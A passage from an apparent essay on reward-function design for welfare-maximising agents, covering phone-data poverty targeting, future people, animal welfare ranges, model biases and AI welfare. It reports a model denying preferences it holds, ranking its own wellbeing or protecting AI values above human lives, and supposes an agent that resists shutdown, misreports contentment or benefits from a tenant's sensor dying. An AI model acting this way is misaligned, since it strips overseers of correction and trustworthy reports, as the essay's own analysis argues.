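Later studies of the method had mixed results. In Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that phone records identified the poorest households nearly as well as surveys of wealth or consumption did. In Bangladesh, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) found that phone records did much worse than a household survey, identifying 32% of roughly the poorest fifth of households compared with the survey's 52%. Meetings of neighbors identified 26%. The researchers ranked households without usable phone data last, which meant ranking them by their lack of data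 instead of their need. This didn't disproportionately exclude the poorest, because households without phones weren't poorer than the rest there. Phone records are far cheaper than surveys, and the researchers estimate that using them would produce the most welfare in up to 30% of countries' aid programmes.

The most important follow-up for a reward function is a randomised trial of the Togo payments, with about 49,000 people. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* reports that, in surveys, the cash slightly improved food security and mental health, by about 0.07 standard deviations each. Welfare predicted from phone records did not reliably show these gains. Rewarding an agent based on those predictions would have given it little incentive to send the money, even though the same kind of data had helped to find the people who needed it. A reward function has to detect whether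 people's lives have improved, which is harder than identifying who is poor. *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025) does report results close to the surveys' after adding data on how people were doing after the payments, but collecting those data requires surveying people again.

### Infants and future people

A reward function built on ratings or payments leaves out babies, who can't answer questionnaires or buy things, even if everyone involved agrees that their welfare counts. Designers can get data on infants with other measures. Hospitals, for example, already estimate newborns' pain from their faces, crying and heart rates.

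Future people produce no data, so a designer has to predict their welfare. Suppose installing a new boiler would lower the welfare of the forty current tenants by 1 point each and raise the welfare of the forty tenants living there in twenty years by 3 points each. If the reward covers only current tenants, the boiler scores −40 and the agent rejects it. If future tenants count fully, it scores +80. With a discount rate of 3% a year it scores about +26, and at 6% about −3, so the agent rejects it again. A high enough discount rate therefore has nearly the same effect as leaving future people out of the reward.

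Averages work better for future tenants than for Ben, whose illness somebody could discover. We can't know how the tenant of flat 12 in 2046 will differ from a typical person, but we can be fairly sure that they will dislike being cold.

### How much can a chicken feel?

Animals show signs of pain and pleasure, but a designer also has to decide how to compare a hen's welfare with a person's. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates of "welfare ranges" for different species. A species' welfare range is the difference between the best and worst its members can feel at a given moment, with the human range set to 1.

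| Species | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The researchers looked for evidence of about 90 traits that might go with a greater capacity to feel, such as anxiety-like behaviour. They combined the traits in several ways and adjusted the results for the probability that the species feels anything at all. This amounts to range normalisation followed by multiplying each species' 0-to-1 scale by an estimate of the scale's actual width.

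The estimates assume that hedonism is true and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. Someone who thinks friendship or achievement makes a life better will want a lower figure for chickens. Critics also doubt that counting traits measures how intensely an animal feels, since it could have many kinds of feeling and feel all of them faintly. Counting neurons instead would give a chicken about 0.003, roughly a hundredth of the median in the table, but nobody has shown that neuron counts measure intensity either.

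Suppose an agent can either raise the welfare of 1,000 hens by 1% of a hen's welfare range each, or raise the welfare of ten people by 10% of the human range each. If helping the people counts as 1, helping the hens counts as 3.3 at the median estimate of a hen's range, 0.02 at the bottom of the interval and 8.7 at the top. A designer who leaves the hens out gives them a weight of 0, which is harder to defend than any of these estimates.

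### How language models weigh animals

A designer could ask a language model to judge animals' welfare instead, but recent tests suggest that its answers would largely repeat existing customs. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models about a thousand statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned fur (49%) much more often than meat (28%). The low overall rate isn't necessarily an error, because a utilitarian would want to know how the pig lived before condemning the jacket. But the difference between fur and meat follows Western habits more closely than it follows any estimate of suffering.

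Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, tested what models do when nobody mentions animals. Ten models acted as travel agents and booked outings for customers. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19%. When the system prompt described a travel company that cares about animals, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

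The comparison with chance is misleading, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They wrote the scenarios so that the harmful outing best matched the customer's request. A model that based its choice only on the request would score close to 0, not the 65% expected by chance, so the low scores don't show a preference for harm. The differences between outings are more informative. Models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they tended to avoid the activities whose effects on animals had received more publicity, so an agent that relied on such judgments would protect the animals people already worry about.

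### Exchange rates between human lives

Language models may also weigh people unequally. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives in different countries. The researchers turned the choices into scores with a relative of the Bradley–Terry model, then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

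Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants fitted to the model's choices. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their scores are equal. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. If a designer used the model's choices as a reward, the welfare sum would include these weights even though no one chose them.

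The ten-to-one figure is less solid than it sounds, because a slight preference can produce it. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a, so it can be huge when a is small. Suppose that multiplying the number of lives by ten raises the score by only 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that picks the Japanese life over the American one in 60% of forced choices then has an exchange rate of ten to one. The curve also isn't utilitarian, because going from 10 lives to 100 adds no more to the score than going from 1 to 10.

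*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five other models, presenting the choices on their own or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, but the ratios between their scores did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and for one pair in ten it was more than about 20 times. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, but in three of the other settings it did so for none of them.

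Some of this instability may come from the arithmetic, because the researchers set the score of "no change" to 0, and a ratio varies widely when its denominator is close to 0. They also compared scores, not numbers of lives, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate would hold in a different setting. The results do show that a designer shouldn't treat one set of answers as a fixed measure of how the model values a life.

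### AI systems as welfare subjects

For AI systems, it is unclear both whether their welfare counts and how to measure it. In 2025, Anthropic tested the preferences of its model Claude Opus 4 by letting it choose between tasks, and the model mostly avoided harmful ones. This is weak evidence about welfare, because a model trained to refuse harmful tasks will avoid them whether or not it feels anything. Trhlik and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which a model's preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how.

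In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective November 12. Business Standard reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. A ban like this doesn't require putting a number on the models' welfare. It restricts users very little, so even a small chance that the models can suffer might justify it.

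Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot, he has also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

The argument about control is a strong one against putting an agent's own welfare into its reward, whether or not models are conscious. If the heating agent earned a point for each day it was content, it would have a reason to resist being shut down, and it might learn to report contentment even when it wasn't content. The argument is weaker against rules for users, because those don't change what the agent maximises. Developers could therefore protect AI systems through such rules and keep the agent's own welfare out of its reward. If the agent can suffer, its reward then leaves out a being whose welfare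 matters, and people have to protect that welfare some other way.

### Changing who is counted

People can change whose welfare gets measured once they know that an agent acts on the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists ways to do this. Designers can grant standing only to their allies or ask loaded questions. Outsiders can hack the system or discourage rivals from taking part. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of all living humans, and a second country kills everyone in the first so that only its own values remain.

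Baum is mainly concerned with systems that combine people's moral views. The motive for killing someone is different when a system adds up welfare. Killing Ben frees his share of the heat, though it doesn't make Ann's heat worth more to her. A neighbor could get the same result more quietly by unplugging Ben's sensor. Baum adds that somebody could manipulate a reward based on experience by changing how much a being can experience, which would create utility monsters.

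The agent can have a reason to change who is counted. If Ben's reading is below the zero point, the total rises when his sensor's battery dies, even though he is just as cold. A designer can remove this incentive by continuing to count a tenant whose data stop, at a score no higher than the last reading.

Baum points out that we can't use the aggregate to determine which of these changes are wrong. Once Ben is no longer in the sum, any objection he has to being removed doesn't count toward it. The designer therefore has to decide separately who may change the list.

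### Ways of including the unmeasured

One option is to let advocates speak for those who can't, as parents do for infants. Wales, for example, has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Advocates can notice things that don't show up in averages, such as Ben's illness, but they also have their own interests and reason to exaggerate. A farmer and an animal charity may both know hens well and still score their welfare very differently, and nobody can ask the hens which score is right.

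Explicit weights, like the welfare ranges for animals, at least let other people see and dispute the assumption. But a weight of 0.332 is useless until somebody uses data to estimate how much better off the hens would be.

An agent that maximises expected welfare uses only the average welfare weight, so reporting wide error bars, though honest, doesn't by itself change what the agent does. For chickens, at least half the probability lies at or above 0.332, so the average weight must be at least 0.166. That is enough for the agent to favour the 1,000 hens over the ten people, however wide the error bars are. A designer who wants the uncertainty to affect the decision would need to add a separate rule, such as referring the decision to a person when the two ends of the interval would lead to different choices.

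For people like Ben, who everyone agrees should count, a constraint is probably the best choice. Suppose the landlord requires at least 4 units of heat for every flat, with or without a sensor. The agent gives Ann 6 and Ben 4, and total welfare is 4.45, almost as high as the 4.47 from an even split. If Ben is ill, the total is 8.4 instead of 3.2. The landlord only has to check that the heat arrives, not how Ben feels about it. But the agent will give Ben exactly 4 units, and the rule protects him only from the cold. If the agent could save fuel by turning off the ventilation in his flat, the landlord would have to anticipate that and add another rule.
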